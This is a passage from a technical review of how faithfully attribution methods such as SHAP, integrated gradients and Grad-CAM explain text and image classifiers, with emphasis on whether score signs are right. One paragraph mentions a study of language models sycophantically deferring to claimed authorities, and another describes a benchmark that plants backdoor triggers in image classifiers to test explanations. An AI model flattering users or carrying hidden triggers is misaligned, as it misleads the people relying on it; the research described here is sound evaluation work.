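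*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) measured removal effects in eleven language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When whole sentences were removed, the effects in one model explained a median of 45% of the variation in another's, compared with 17% for single words. The effects of removing larger units are therefore easier to reproduce across models, but they can't show which word in a sentence was responsible.

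Deleting a word also moves every later word to a new position. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by keeping the position and treating its content as unknown, so that any token in the vocabulary could fill it. BERT-based classifiers have a mask token for such gaps because BERT is trained with one. Models that generate text from left to right usually have none, so evaluators blank the word's vector, block attention to the word, or replace it with the end-of-text token.

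### Negation and contrast

Suppose a classifier gives "The food was not good" a probability of 0.9 for "negative". The probability is 0.7 without "good", 0.1 without "not", and 0.5 without either word. These invented numbers give the following scores:

| | not | good |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Shapley value | +0.5 | −0.1 |

In "not good", the word "good" supports the negative verdict because "not good" is a stronger complaint than "not" alone. Its Shapley value for that verdict is negative because half of the average comes from the case without "not", where "good" is plain praise. A reader who judges signs by the tone of the words would accept the Shapley value and reject the effect of removing "good", although both are correct.

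Such cases are probably common in negative reviews. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) found that negations in negative reviews of scientific papers mostly attach to positive words. Negated negative words are less of a problem because, as the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) explains, negation tends to make positive words negative but negative words only less negative, so "not terrible" is still not positive.

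A classifier can also handle negation incorrectly. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present *EvalxNLP*, a software package for comparing attribution methods, and show heatmaps for "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", which their classifier mislabeled. If the word "masterpiece" pushed the classifier toward the wrong label, a faithful attribution has to show the word supporting that label.

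Sentences with "but" are more useful for testing signs because they often contain evidence for both classes. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) notes that the clause after "but" usually determines the overall sentiment. Words before "but" should therefore often have negative scores. An evaluator would first need to check that the classifier understands the sentence, and could use the criterion in *SentiBERT* (2020), which introduces a sentiment model. It counts a contrastive sentence as correct only if the model classifies both halves and the whole sentence correctly. If the classifier meets this criterion, a wrong sign would be harder to blame on it.

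### Internal features of GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed took the internal features they tested in GPT-2 Small from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable concept. Because the features are not words, the results do not directly show how faithful word heatmaps are.

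The model has 124 million parameters. Xie and Al-Moubayed took its layer-7 activations at the last token of each SST-2 sentence and trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from the autoencoder's features. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer. They used SHAP and the other attribution methods to explain a probe's output.

To test the scores, they edited one feature at a time inside GPT-2, either setting it to zero (ablation) or adding a fixed amount to it (steering). They then measured how much each edit changed the difference between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful" ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The baseline was the autoencoder's reconstruction of the unedited activations, so reconstruction errors did not count as effects. They tested the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

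In the results below, importance is the absolute rank correlation with the effects of steering at the last token, and direction is the signed one. Asterisks mark the results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests:

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
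| Hidden layer | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer | Input times gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |

For the linear probe, averaging probably explains much of SHAP's failure on direction. The table uses the average SHAP value of each feature over 2,000 sentences, which for a linear probe is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j-\mu_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is its mean activation over those sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its mean over 100 background sentences. Both samples come from random splits of the same dataset, so the two means differ only by chance. If the weight is 2 and the first mean is 0.50, a background mean of 0.45 gives a score of +0.10, and one of 0.55 gives −0.10. Increasing the feature would raise the probe's output in both cases. The average score therefore has a nearly arbitrary sign, but its magnitude still tends to be larger for features with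 large weights and variable activations.

The study also explains a probe but tests the explanations on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to learn whether GPT-2 itself uses the features. But a score can describe the probe correctly and still fail the test if GPT-2 uses the feature differently.

Many of the tests were not significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient are identical for that probe, so only two of the four are distinct. For the other probe, two of seven were significant, and none were when they steered at every token instead of only the last. They also repeated the tests on ten random draws of 20 features, and none of those 150 tests was significant after correction. This is weak evidence against the main results, because a test with 20 features can easily miss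 a correlation of 0.3. The average correlations over the ten draws were 0.264 for SHAP on importance and 0.320 for the probe weights on direction, close to the results for all 116 features. However, the draws came from those same features, so they don't independently confirm the results.

### Scores for one sentence and averages over many

Xie and Al-Moubayed next compared each sentence's own SHAP values, which they call local, with the global averages. They ablated features in 100 sentences, using the top 20 by local score and the top 20 by global score for each sentence, and calculated the correlations within that set.

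Local scores have an unfair advantage in this comparison. Many features with high global scores are inactive in a given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Local scores benefit from recording which features are active, even if they rank the active ones poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore repeated the comparison with active features only:

| Probe | Property | Local, all features | Global, all features | Local, active only | Global, active only |
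|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Importance | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Hidden layer | Importance | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Hidden layer | Direction | 0.102 | −0.239 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

When only active features are included, the local advantage on importance disappears for the linear probe and reverses for the other. The advantage on direction remains, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

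That conclusion is reasonable, but local scores are only slightly better than chance on direction. Most of the gap comes from global scores that have the wrong sign. Reversing the sign of every global score would give correlations of 0.311 and 0.438, well above the local ones. All 100 sentences also share one set of global scores and one background sample, so a chance error in that sample would affect every sentence. Repeating the comparison with several backgrounds would show whether the negative correlations persist.

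### Adding and deleting a sentiment word

To make the minimal pairs, Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added "it was" and a sentiment word to the end of a neutral one. They tested whether attribution scores could identify the features whose activation had changed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. Local SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. The probe weights reached 0.610 for insertions and 0.503 for deletions.

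GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the model's response was not the main obstacle. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence.

The position of the edit could also explain the difference. The activations come from the last token, and the inserted word is right next to it, while the deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. An insertion also adds a whole clause. Adding the clause at the beginning instead would separate the effect of position from that of insertion. Either way, the AUROC measures whether the scores identify the changed features, not whether their signs are right.

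### Soft removal and the number of words kept

Generative language models can also act as classifiers, for example by answering "Positive" or "Negative". To test attributions on them, some researchers use soft removal, which keeps each word at random with a probability equal to its attribution score. They compare the model's output probabilities before and after using the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions. With $D_0$ for the distance when every word vector is zero, the two measures are

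$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}\qquad\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{D_{\text{drop}}}{D_0}$$

$D_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when high-scoring words are likely to be kept, and $D_{\text{drop}}$ is the distance when they are likely to be dropped. Higher values are better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) identified a flaw in these measures. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the output changes less and its soft sufficiency rises. For comprehensiveness, high scores remove more of the text, which also improves the method's result.

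Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i^{\,\alpha}=\pi$$

Four words with scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01 average 0.335. Raising each score to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.5, the target. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps two of the four words on average. Each method gets its own $\alpha$, so all methods keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

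The correction changes the ranking considerably. These are results for IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, and value zeroing scores each token by the effect of blanking its internal representation:

| Scores | Average words kept, original | Soft sufficiency, original | Soft sufficiency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
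| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores ranked near the top under the original measure but rank last after the correction, while attention and value zeroing move from the bottom to the top. These changes also cast doubt on earlier results from soft removal. Dhaini and colleagues chose soft measures for their package because they considered them more accurate, and found that DeepLIFT gave the most faithful explanations for film reviews. That ranking may partly reflect the size of each method's scores.

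After the correction, the methods score similarly, and random scores are only about 0.05 behind the best method. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, random scores even had higher average comprehensiveness than integrated gradients (0.377 versus 0.366). Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models tested, but it had an advantage over the other methods because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model, using the number that scored best on these same measures.

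Neither version tests the sign of an attribution score, because the probability of keeping a word cannot be negative and the Hellinger distance does not show which way the prediction moved. Grad-ELLM also sets negative scores to zero.

### Predicting the effect of any set of words

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used two tests that do keep the direction of the change. They wanted to find which parts of a prompt, called sources, led a model to produce a given response. A source can be a token or a sentence. Their method, AT2, scores each source by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from the model's attention heads, the separate units that compute attention in each layer. It learns one weight per head from 2,000 training examples, by removing random halves of each example's sources and measuring how the response's probability changes.

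The top-$k$ drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, applied to the $k$ highest-scoring sources, with $k=5$ in these experiments. For the other test, the evaluator draws many random sets of sources, keeping each source with probability one half, and adds up the scores of the sources in each set. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response.

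Because the sets differ in size, this test can detect some errors that faithfulness correlation misses. Suppose the effects of the words simply added up, and the evaluator used an ordinary correlation instead of ranks. Over all such sets, the correlation would be

$$\frac{\sum_i \phi_i\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}}$$

Each word adds to the numerator if its score has the right sign and subtracts from it otherwise, and words with large scores and effects count most. Attribution C of the example review has a perfect faithfulness correlation despite its two wrong signs, but it would get only 0.54 on this measure. B would get 0.45, and A would get −0.11, mainly because its score for "good" has the wrong sign. The measure still combines errors of sign and size in one number.

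Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each response, and consistently beat the plain average of attention weights, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 learned from the same kind of removal that the tests use, which favours it, but the test examples were new. The results suggest that attention is useful for predicting removal effects once a method has learned which heads to rely on.

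### Signs on larger language models

Newer methods produce signed scores for models with billions of parameters. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes when end-of-text tokens replace the chosen prompt tokens. It runs the model on both prompts, then works backwards through each operation using the average slope between the two runs, rather than the slope at one point as in ordinary backpropagation. The token scores therefore satisfy completeness. On Qwen3-8B, the method had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks.

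That test replaces tokens with the same end-of-text token that the method uses, which again favours the method. Like other removal curves, it is a weak check on negative scores. Two other measures use only the positive scores. One measures how well the scores find annotated evidence, and the other compares their size with the fall in the response's probability. Even when the scores add up to the correct total, a token's score can have the wrong sign, because errors on different tokens can cancel.

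*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) applied integrated gradients to 2.44 million prompt tokens to study why models defer to claimed authorities. About half the tokens had negative scores, and the largest negative scores went mostly to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". The paper interprets negative scores as resistance to the model's answer and leaves them out of its main measure. But about half the scores would also be negative if their signs were random. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores and checking whether the answer became more probable would show whether those scores reflect resistance or random signs.

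Chlenski and colleagues give a reason to expect that signs are harder to get right than sizes. Removing part of a prompt changes the model's final internal vector by some amount $\Delta z$. If $v$ is the direction in that space that separates "yes" from "no", the change in log-odds is

$$\Delta\ell=\|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z,v)$$

The sign depends only on the angle between the two vectors. When sentences were removed from BoolQ prompts, the lengths $\|\Delta z\|$ in one open model explained a median of 84% of the variation in another model's lengths, while the cosines explained only 20% of the variation in the other model's cosines. For single words, the cosines explained only 2%. So a missing word produces changes of similar length in different models but pushes their answers in different directions.

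They also report that attention in one model explains almost none of the variation in another model's removal effects, with a median of 0.2% for average attention on BoolQ. Their formula compares attention, which is never negative, with signed effects, so attention could track the size of the effects fairly well and still get a low result. The figure is therefore poor evidence about importance.

Together, these studies cover models from GPT-2 Small to 70 billion parameters. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) adds tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, which check whether removing the top-ranked tokens lowers the probability of the correct next word and whether keeping them preserves it. Chlenski and colleagues also measured removal effects in closed models such as GPT-4o, but they compared models with one another and did not check attribution signs against the effects. The separate evidence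 on signs comes from much smaller systems, in Xie and Al-Moubayed's work on internal features and Liu and colleagues' work on recurrent and convolutional text classifiers. The violation test used by Liu and colleagues would take little compute on Llama or Qwen, since it needs only one extra run of the model per text once the attribution is available.

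## Image classifiers, and how they compare with text classifiers

The violation test would also take little compute on an image classifier, provided that the heatmap keeps the sign of each score. Heatmaps often lose the signs because the software that draws them combines, clips or rescales the scores.

### How heatmaps lose the sign

A colour pixel consists of three values, for red, green and blue, and an attribution method scores each of them separately. A heatmap shows one number per pixel, so the software has to pool the three scores. Take one pixel with channel scores of +0.5, −0.4 and 0, and a second with exactly the opposite scores. The usual rules give:

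| Pooling rule | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Add the scores, then take the absolute value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Take absolute values, then add | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Square the scores, then add | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Set negative scores to zero, then add | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Only plain addition shows that the first pixel supports the class and the second opposes it. The rule also affects the ranking. A third pixel with scores of +0.3, 0 and 0 ranks above the first pixel under plain addition, but far below it if the software takes absolute values first.

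Plain addition is the right rule for comparison with a removal effect, because a removal test replaces all three colour values at once. If their effects are additive, removing the first pixel lowers the output by 0.1. The figure of 0.9 is how far the output could move if someone changed each colour separately in the most effective direction. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows two heatmaps for each explanation, one with the plain sum over the channels and one with the absolute value of that sum, so readers can see the signs that the second heatmap leaves out.

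Evaluators also pool scores. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) note in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* that common tests of whether a heatmap falls on the right object start by squaring or clipping the channel scores. Squaring makes strong evidence against a class count as much as equally strong evidence for it.

Grad-CAM's last step sets negative scores to zero, so a region that counts strongly against the class looks the same as one that has no effect on the prediction.

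Rescaling is a less obvious problem. Many programs rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 before choosing colours. If the lowest score is −0.4 and the highest is 0.5, a pixel with no effect ends up at 0.44, near the middle of the colour scale. This preserves the order of the pixels, but a reader can no longer tell which ones support the prediction and which oppose it.

### From pixels to patches

A 224 by 224 photograph, a standard size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. If an attribution satisfies completeness and explains a rise of 0.9 in the class probability, the average pixel gets a score of about 0.00002. For the same rise, the average token in a 231-token film review, the average length in the IMDB dataset, gets about 0.004, roughly 200 times as much.

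Removing one pixel has even less effect than this average suggests, because its neighbours show nearly the same thing. A slightly different replacement colour could easily reverse the sign of such a small effect, so testing the sign of the single highest-scoring pixel would mostly measure noise.

Evaluators remove larger units instead. A grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares divides the same photograph into 196 patches, which would have an average score of about 0.005, close to that of a word in a long review. The grid also suits vision transformers, many of which process an image as a sequence of such patches, much as a language model processes tokens.

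Like pooling over colours, pooling over space can hide opposing evidence. A patch might contain the edge of a dog's ear, which supports "dog", and a piece of a cat basket, which counts against it. The patch's score is the sum of both, so moving the grid by a few pixels could change its sign.

### A coefficient for groups of pixels

An evaluator can also group pixels by their scores instead of their positions. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* because they saw two faults in removal curves. When the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels are removed, the other nine tenths are already gone, so the curve can't show what that last tenth contributes to the intact image. Curves also don't reflect how far apart the scores are.

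Their salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, or SaCo, works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by score and cut the ranking into $K$ groups of equal size, $G_1$ to $G_K$. With $K=10$, the first group is the highest-scoring tenth.
2. Add up the scores within each group to get $\phi(G_i)$.
3. Replace the pixels of one group with the image's mean value, leave the rest of the image intact, and record the fall in the probability of the predicted class, $\Delta(G_i)$. Do this for every group.
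4. Compare every pair of groups. If the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a fall as the other, add the difference between their scores to a running total. Otherwise subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

In symbols, with $\sigma_{ij}=1$ if $\Delta(G_i)\ge\Delta(G_j)$ and $-1$ otherwise,

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,\big[\phi(G_i)-\phi(G_j)\big]}{\sum_{i<j}\big[\phi(G_i)-\phi(G_j)\big]}$$

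The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Suppose three groups have scores of 60, 30 and 10, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.02 and 0.10 respectively. The scores correctly rank the first group above the other two, so the differences of 30 and 50 are added. They wrongly rank the second group above the third, so the difference of 20 is subtracted. Dividing the total of 60 by the sum of the three differences, 100, gives a coefficient of 0.6.

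The formula keeps the sign of each fall in probability, so the coefficient tests whether the scores rank the groups from most supportive to most opposed. Wu and colleagues describe it as a test of whether higher scores mean more influence, but a group whose removal raises the probability by 0.30 ranks below one whose removal has no effect. Treating each word of the example review as a group gives −0.13 for attribution A, which has perfect magnitudes but ranks the opposing word "good" highest. B gets 0.54, and C gets a perfect 1 despite its two wrong signs.

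Like faithfulness correlation, SaCo uses groups of equal size, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. In the three-group example, subtracting 40 from each total gives 20, −10 and −30. The coefficient is still 0.6, although two groups that support the class now have negative scores. SaCo therefore can't detect a zero in the wrong place, though it can detect a wrong order. For the same reason, a signed heatmap and a copy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 always get the same result.

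Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on three vision transformers and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet). SaCo had rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.22 with four older measures, all based on removing pixels cumulatively. The older measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues conclude that the older measures overlap and neglect faithfulness. But low correlations alone can't establish whether SaCo or the older measures are flawed, and a shared removal procedure would make the older measures agree even if they were all good.

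Random scores provide better evidence. SaCo gave them a value near zero on every dataset, as it should. On the older measures, random scores did about as well as some published methods and better than others, including transformer attribution. This can happen when so much of the image is replaced that the classifier fails regardless of which pixels are chosen. In one photograph of a bird, replacing the 30% of pixels ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9 for all three heatmaps tested, one of which was random.

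These are the coefficients on ImageNet, averaged over the three transformers:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic attention attribution | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
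| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The first two methods, which both discard negative products, also had the lowest violation rates in Liu and colleagues' tests on visual question answering. A method's rank also depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT, another method for transformers, ranks sixth with five groups and second with twenty.

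A further experiment tested two parts of the best-performing method, separately and together. With ten groups, attention from the last layer alone scored 0.184. Combining attention from all layers scored 0.245, multiplying the last layer's attention by its gradient scored 0.378, and doing both scored 0.456. The gradient made the larger difference, as in Liu and colleagues' results.

### Absolute scores on classifiers with a backdoor

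Both SaCo and removal curves damage the image. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this damage by adding a faint watermark, the trigger, to some training images and relabeling those images as a target class. The trained classifier then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class, so a faithful explanation of this wrong prediction should highlight the trigger.

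To score a heatmap, they take its highest-scoring pixels and restore them from the clean original. If those pixels cover the trigger, the classifier returns to the correct label. Their attack success rate is the share of images that the classifier still assigns to the target class. A second measure, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that were selected. Restoring a pixel's original colour is much less disruptive than replacing it with grey or black.

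Yang and colleagues used this set-up to compare original scores with absolute ones on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They restored as many pixels as the trigger contained. All three gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, did better with absolute values on every dataset. Grad-CAM performed about the same either way once they turned off the step that sets negative scores to zero. Methods based on integrated gradients fell between Grad-CAM and the gradient-based methods, and depended less on absolute values for datasets with darker images.

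Taking absolute values helps, which may seem odd because it discards the sign of each score. The trigger supports the target class, so a correct signed attribution should give its pixels positive scores. The original object opposes that class, so its pixels should have negative scores, and taking absolute values should only move them up the ranking, closer to or above the trigger's pixels.

As in Cai and colleagues' tests, the problem is the sign of the raw gradient, which gives the effect of brightening a pixel. Suppose the trigger darkens a pixel from 0.8 to 0.5, and the gradient there is −2, so that each added unit of brightness lowers the target score by 2. Darkening the pixel then raises the score by about 0.6, yet the raw gradient places the pixel near the bottom of the ranking. Taking the absolute value moves it near the top, but this is a crude fix. Multiplying the gradient by the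 change of −0.3 gives +0.6, which has the right sign and a meaningful size.

For integrated gradients, Yang and colleagues suggest that a dark image lies closer to the black baseline, so the gradients have less room to fluctuate along the path between them. In the rest of their benchmark, they use absolute scores only for the gradient-based methods and keep the signs for the others, because completeness holds only for signed scores.

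The benchmark can't show whether negative scores are right, because it has ground truth only for evidence that supports the target class. Testing negative scores would require a second trigger that lowers the score of a class.

### Where positive and negative scores fall

Cedro and Chlebus propose a measure that does use both signs. Dual-polarity precision requires a mask, an outline drawn by a person around the animal or the diseased tissue. It averages two shares:

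$$P_{\text{pos}}=\frac{\text{positive scores inside the mask}}{\text{all positive scores}}\qquad P_{\text{neg}}=\frac{\text{negative scores outside the mask}}{\text{all negative scores}}$$

$$\text{DPP}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{pos}}+P_{\text{neg}})$$

Scores are measured here by their total size. If 60% of the positive total lies inside the mask and 80% of the negative total lies outside it, the result is 0.7.

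The measure separates the sign of the scores from their size better than its developers suggest. If a heatmap puts a share $q$ of its total size inside the mask but assigns signs at random, about $q$ of the positive total is inside and about $1-q$ of the negative total is outside. The average is therefore about 0.5 whatever $q$ is, even when the heatmap is entirely on the right object.

Cedro and Chlebus tested five attribution methods on eleven networks and three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID patients, photographs of cats and dogs, and X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). They converted every image to a single grey channel, so colour pooling did not arise. These are the ranges over the eleven networks:

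| Dataset | Average share of the image inside the mask | Integrated gradients | Patch permutation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 18.1% | 0.495–0.503 | 0.478–0.614 | 0.097–0.149 |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 0.499–0.504 | 0.453–0.509 | 0.155–0.225 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.500–0.502 | 0.494–0.502 | 0.007–0.010 |

Integrated gradients, plain gradients and GradientSHAP (an approximation of SHAP values) are at chance everywhere. Only patch permutation, which swaps 16-by-16-pixel patches between images and measures the change, clearly exceeds 0.5, and only on the COVID X-rays. This fits the idea that patches have more stable signs than pixels.

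Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so its second share is zero and its best possible result is 0.5. If its positive scores were scattered at random, the share inside the mask would equal the fraction of the image the mask covers. Half of that share is the chance level, which is about 0.15 for cats and dogs, 0.09 for the COVID X-rays and 0.007 for pneumothorax. Grad-CAM is only modestly above chance on the first two datasets and barely above it on the third. Cedro and Chlebus instead give its chance level as zero and read its results on cats and dogs as clearly above chance.

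None of this measures polarity consistency, because the test doesn't measure how a region affects the output. A dog's pointed ear may lie inside the mask but lower the score for "dog" because the network associates pointed ears with cats. A faithful attribution would then be penalised for correctly giving the ear a negative score. Correct positive scores can also fall outside the mask, for example when a classifier recognises a car partly by the road. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that their pneumothorax models may rely on cues outside the marked tissue. Dual-polarity precision therefore measures agreement with a person's idea of where the evidence should be, which is a form of plausibility.

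### Signed and squared gradients

Another recent experiment turns the sign on and off within one method. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the usual path from a black image to the photograph. At each step they divide the change in output among the pixels, with weights that depend on the squared gradients:

$$\phi_i=\sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta s^{(k)}\qquad\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

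Here $\delta s^{(k)}$ is the change in output at step $k$, $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are on the largest gradients. The signed variant multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient.

On six networks, the squared version did better on every removal test and the signed version overlapped better with the object. These are the results for two of the networks:

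| Network | Version | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Overlap with the object (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | squared | 0.693 | 0.490 | 0.120 |
| ViT-Base | signed | 0.412 | 0.748 | 0.184 |
| ResNet-101 | squared | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-101 | signed | 0.311 | 0.700 | 0.251 |

Myana and colleagues explain this by cancellation. A background pixel may push the output up at one step of the path and down at the next. In the signed version, these contributions sum to nearly zero, which clears the background from the heatmap and leaves the object. But the network may still respond to that pixel in the finished photograph, in which case removing it changes the output even though the heatmap shows no effect.

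They also argue that the squared version keeps the sign where it matters, because its final scores can be negative. But a score's sign may not show whether the feature raised or lowered the output. For example, if the output is $3x_1-2x_2$ and both features go from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and integrated gradients gives scores of +3 and −2. With $\tau=3$, their usual setting, the squared version gives +0.84 and +0.16. The second feature gets a positive score even though it lowers the output by 2, because all features share the sign of the total change at each step. A negative score in this method means that the feature had a large gradient while the output was falling, whether the feature itself raised or lowered the output.

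The signed variant fixes the example, but it fails when the output falls. For $2x_1-3x_2$, it gives the first feature −0.16 and the second +0.84, reversing both signs. The experiment is good evidence that raw gradient signs make rankings worse on removal tests, as Hooker and colleagues' results with squared gradients had suggested, but it provides little evidence about attributions whose signs are correct.

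### Nine measures on colour images

Kavak and Wachinger compared signed and absolute gradients directly, among fifteen attribution methods. They used two networks and three datasets of photographs, and kept the scores for red, green and blue separate. Their reason for scoring signed attributions was that an earlier test of faithfulness correlation had used absolute scores and found values near zero for three well-regarded methods. These are their averages for the gradient:

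| Measure | Signed gradient | Absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.254 | 0.280 |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.244 | 0.346 |
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | −0.008 | 0.006 |
| Monotonicity correlation (high is good) | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Top pixel inside the object (high is good) | 0.678 | 0.670 |
| Similarity to the map for another class (low is good) | 0.484 | 0.562 |

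Absolute values are much better on insertion and slightly worse on deletion, so the advice to take absolute gradients doesn't hold for every removal test. Kavak and Wachinger included the measures in the two identical rows to check signed scores, but exactly equal averages over six combinations of network and dataset suggest that the software took absolute values before computing the measures. An evaluator who wants to test signs should first check for this, for example by reversing every sign and seeing whether the result changes.

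The last row also matters for polarity because, with two classes, anything that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount. A correct signed heatmap for the second class is therefore the heatmap for the first with every sign reversed. A map that is the same for both classes must be wrong for one of them. Guided backpropagation, an older method for producing sharp heatmaps, had a similarity of 0.98 between classes. Its faithfulness correlation was 0.000, yet its top pixel fell inside the object 84% of the time.

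Even with signs, most methods had low faithfulness correlations. Integrated gradients scored 0.024 with a black baseline and 0.074 with a single random-noise image as the baseline. Averaging over 16 such images gave 0.207, the best result. Kavak and Wachinger attribute the improvement to a weakness of the black baseline, which gives dark pixels no credit because they hardly differ from it. For this reason, a ski mask in one of their photographs is nearly invisible in the heatmap.

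However, part of the gain may come from how the test replaces pixels. It uses the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey. The random images also average to mid-grey, so the new baseline matches the replacement value much better than black does. Repeating the test with black replacements would show how much of the advantage remains.

### The same measures on photographs and film reviews

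These results come from images alone, but *M4*, a 2023 benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues, evaluated attributions for both images and text. The image tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five convolutional networks and four vision transformers. The text tests used a set of film reviews and five transformers: three versions of BERT, plus the closely related ERNIE 2.0 and RoBERTa.

Two of their five measures are the AOPC and infidelity. The third is the area between two removal curves, one that starts with the highest-scoring features and one that starts with the lowest. The fourth, PScore, is the similarity between a model's heatmap and the average heatmap of many models. The fifth checks whether a heatmap highlights patches they painted onto images to reverse the labels.

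The results for ResNet-50 show why a second curve helps:

| Scores | AOPC (high is good) | Area between the curves (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 |

Random scores do almost as well as Grad-CAM on AOPC, much as Wu and colleagues found on transformers. The area between the two curves excludes the damage that any removal would do, because that damage appears in both. On this measure, the result for random scores falls to nearly zero, and Grad-CAM moves from last of the three real methods to first.

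The area between the curves is also the closest thing in the benchmark to a test of signs. If the lowest-scoring features oppose the class, removing them first raises the class's probability and widens the gap. But a method can also produce a wide gap by ranking irrelevant features last, so the measure doesn't separate importance correlation from polarity consistency.
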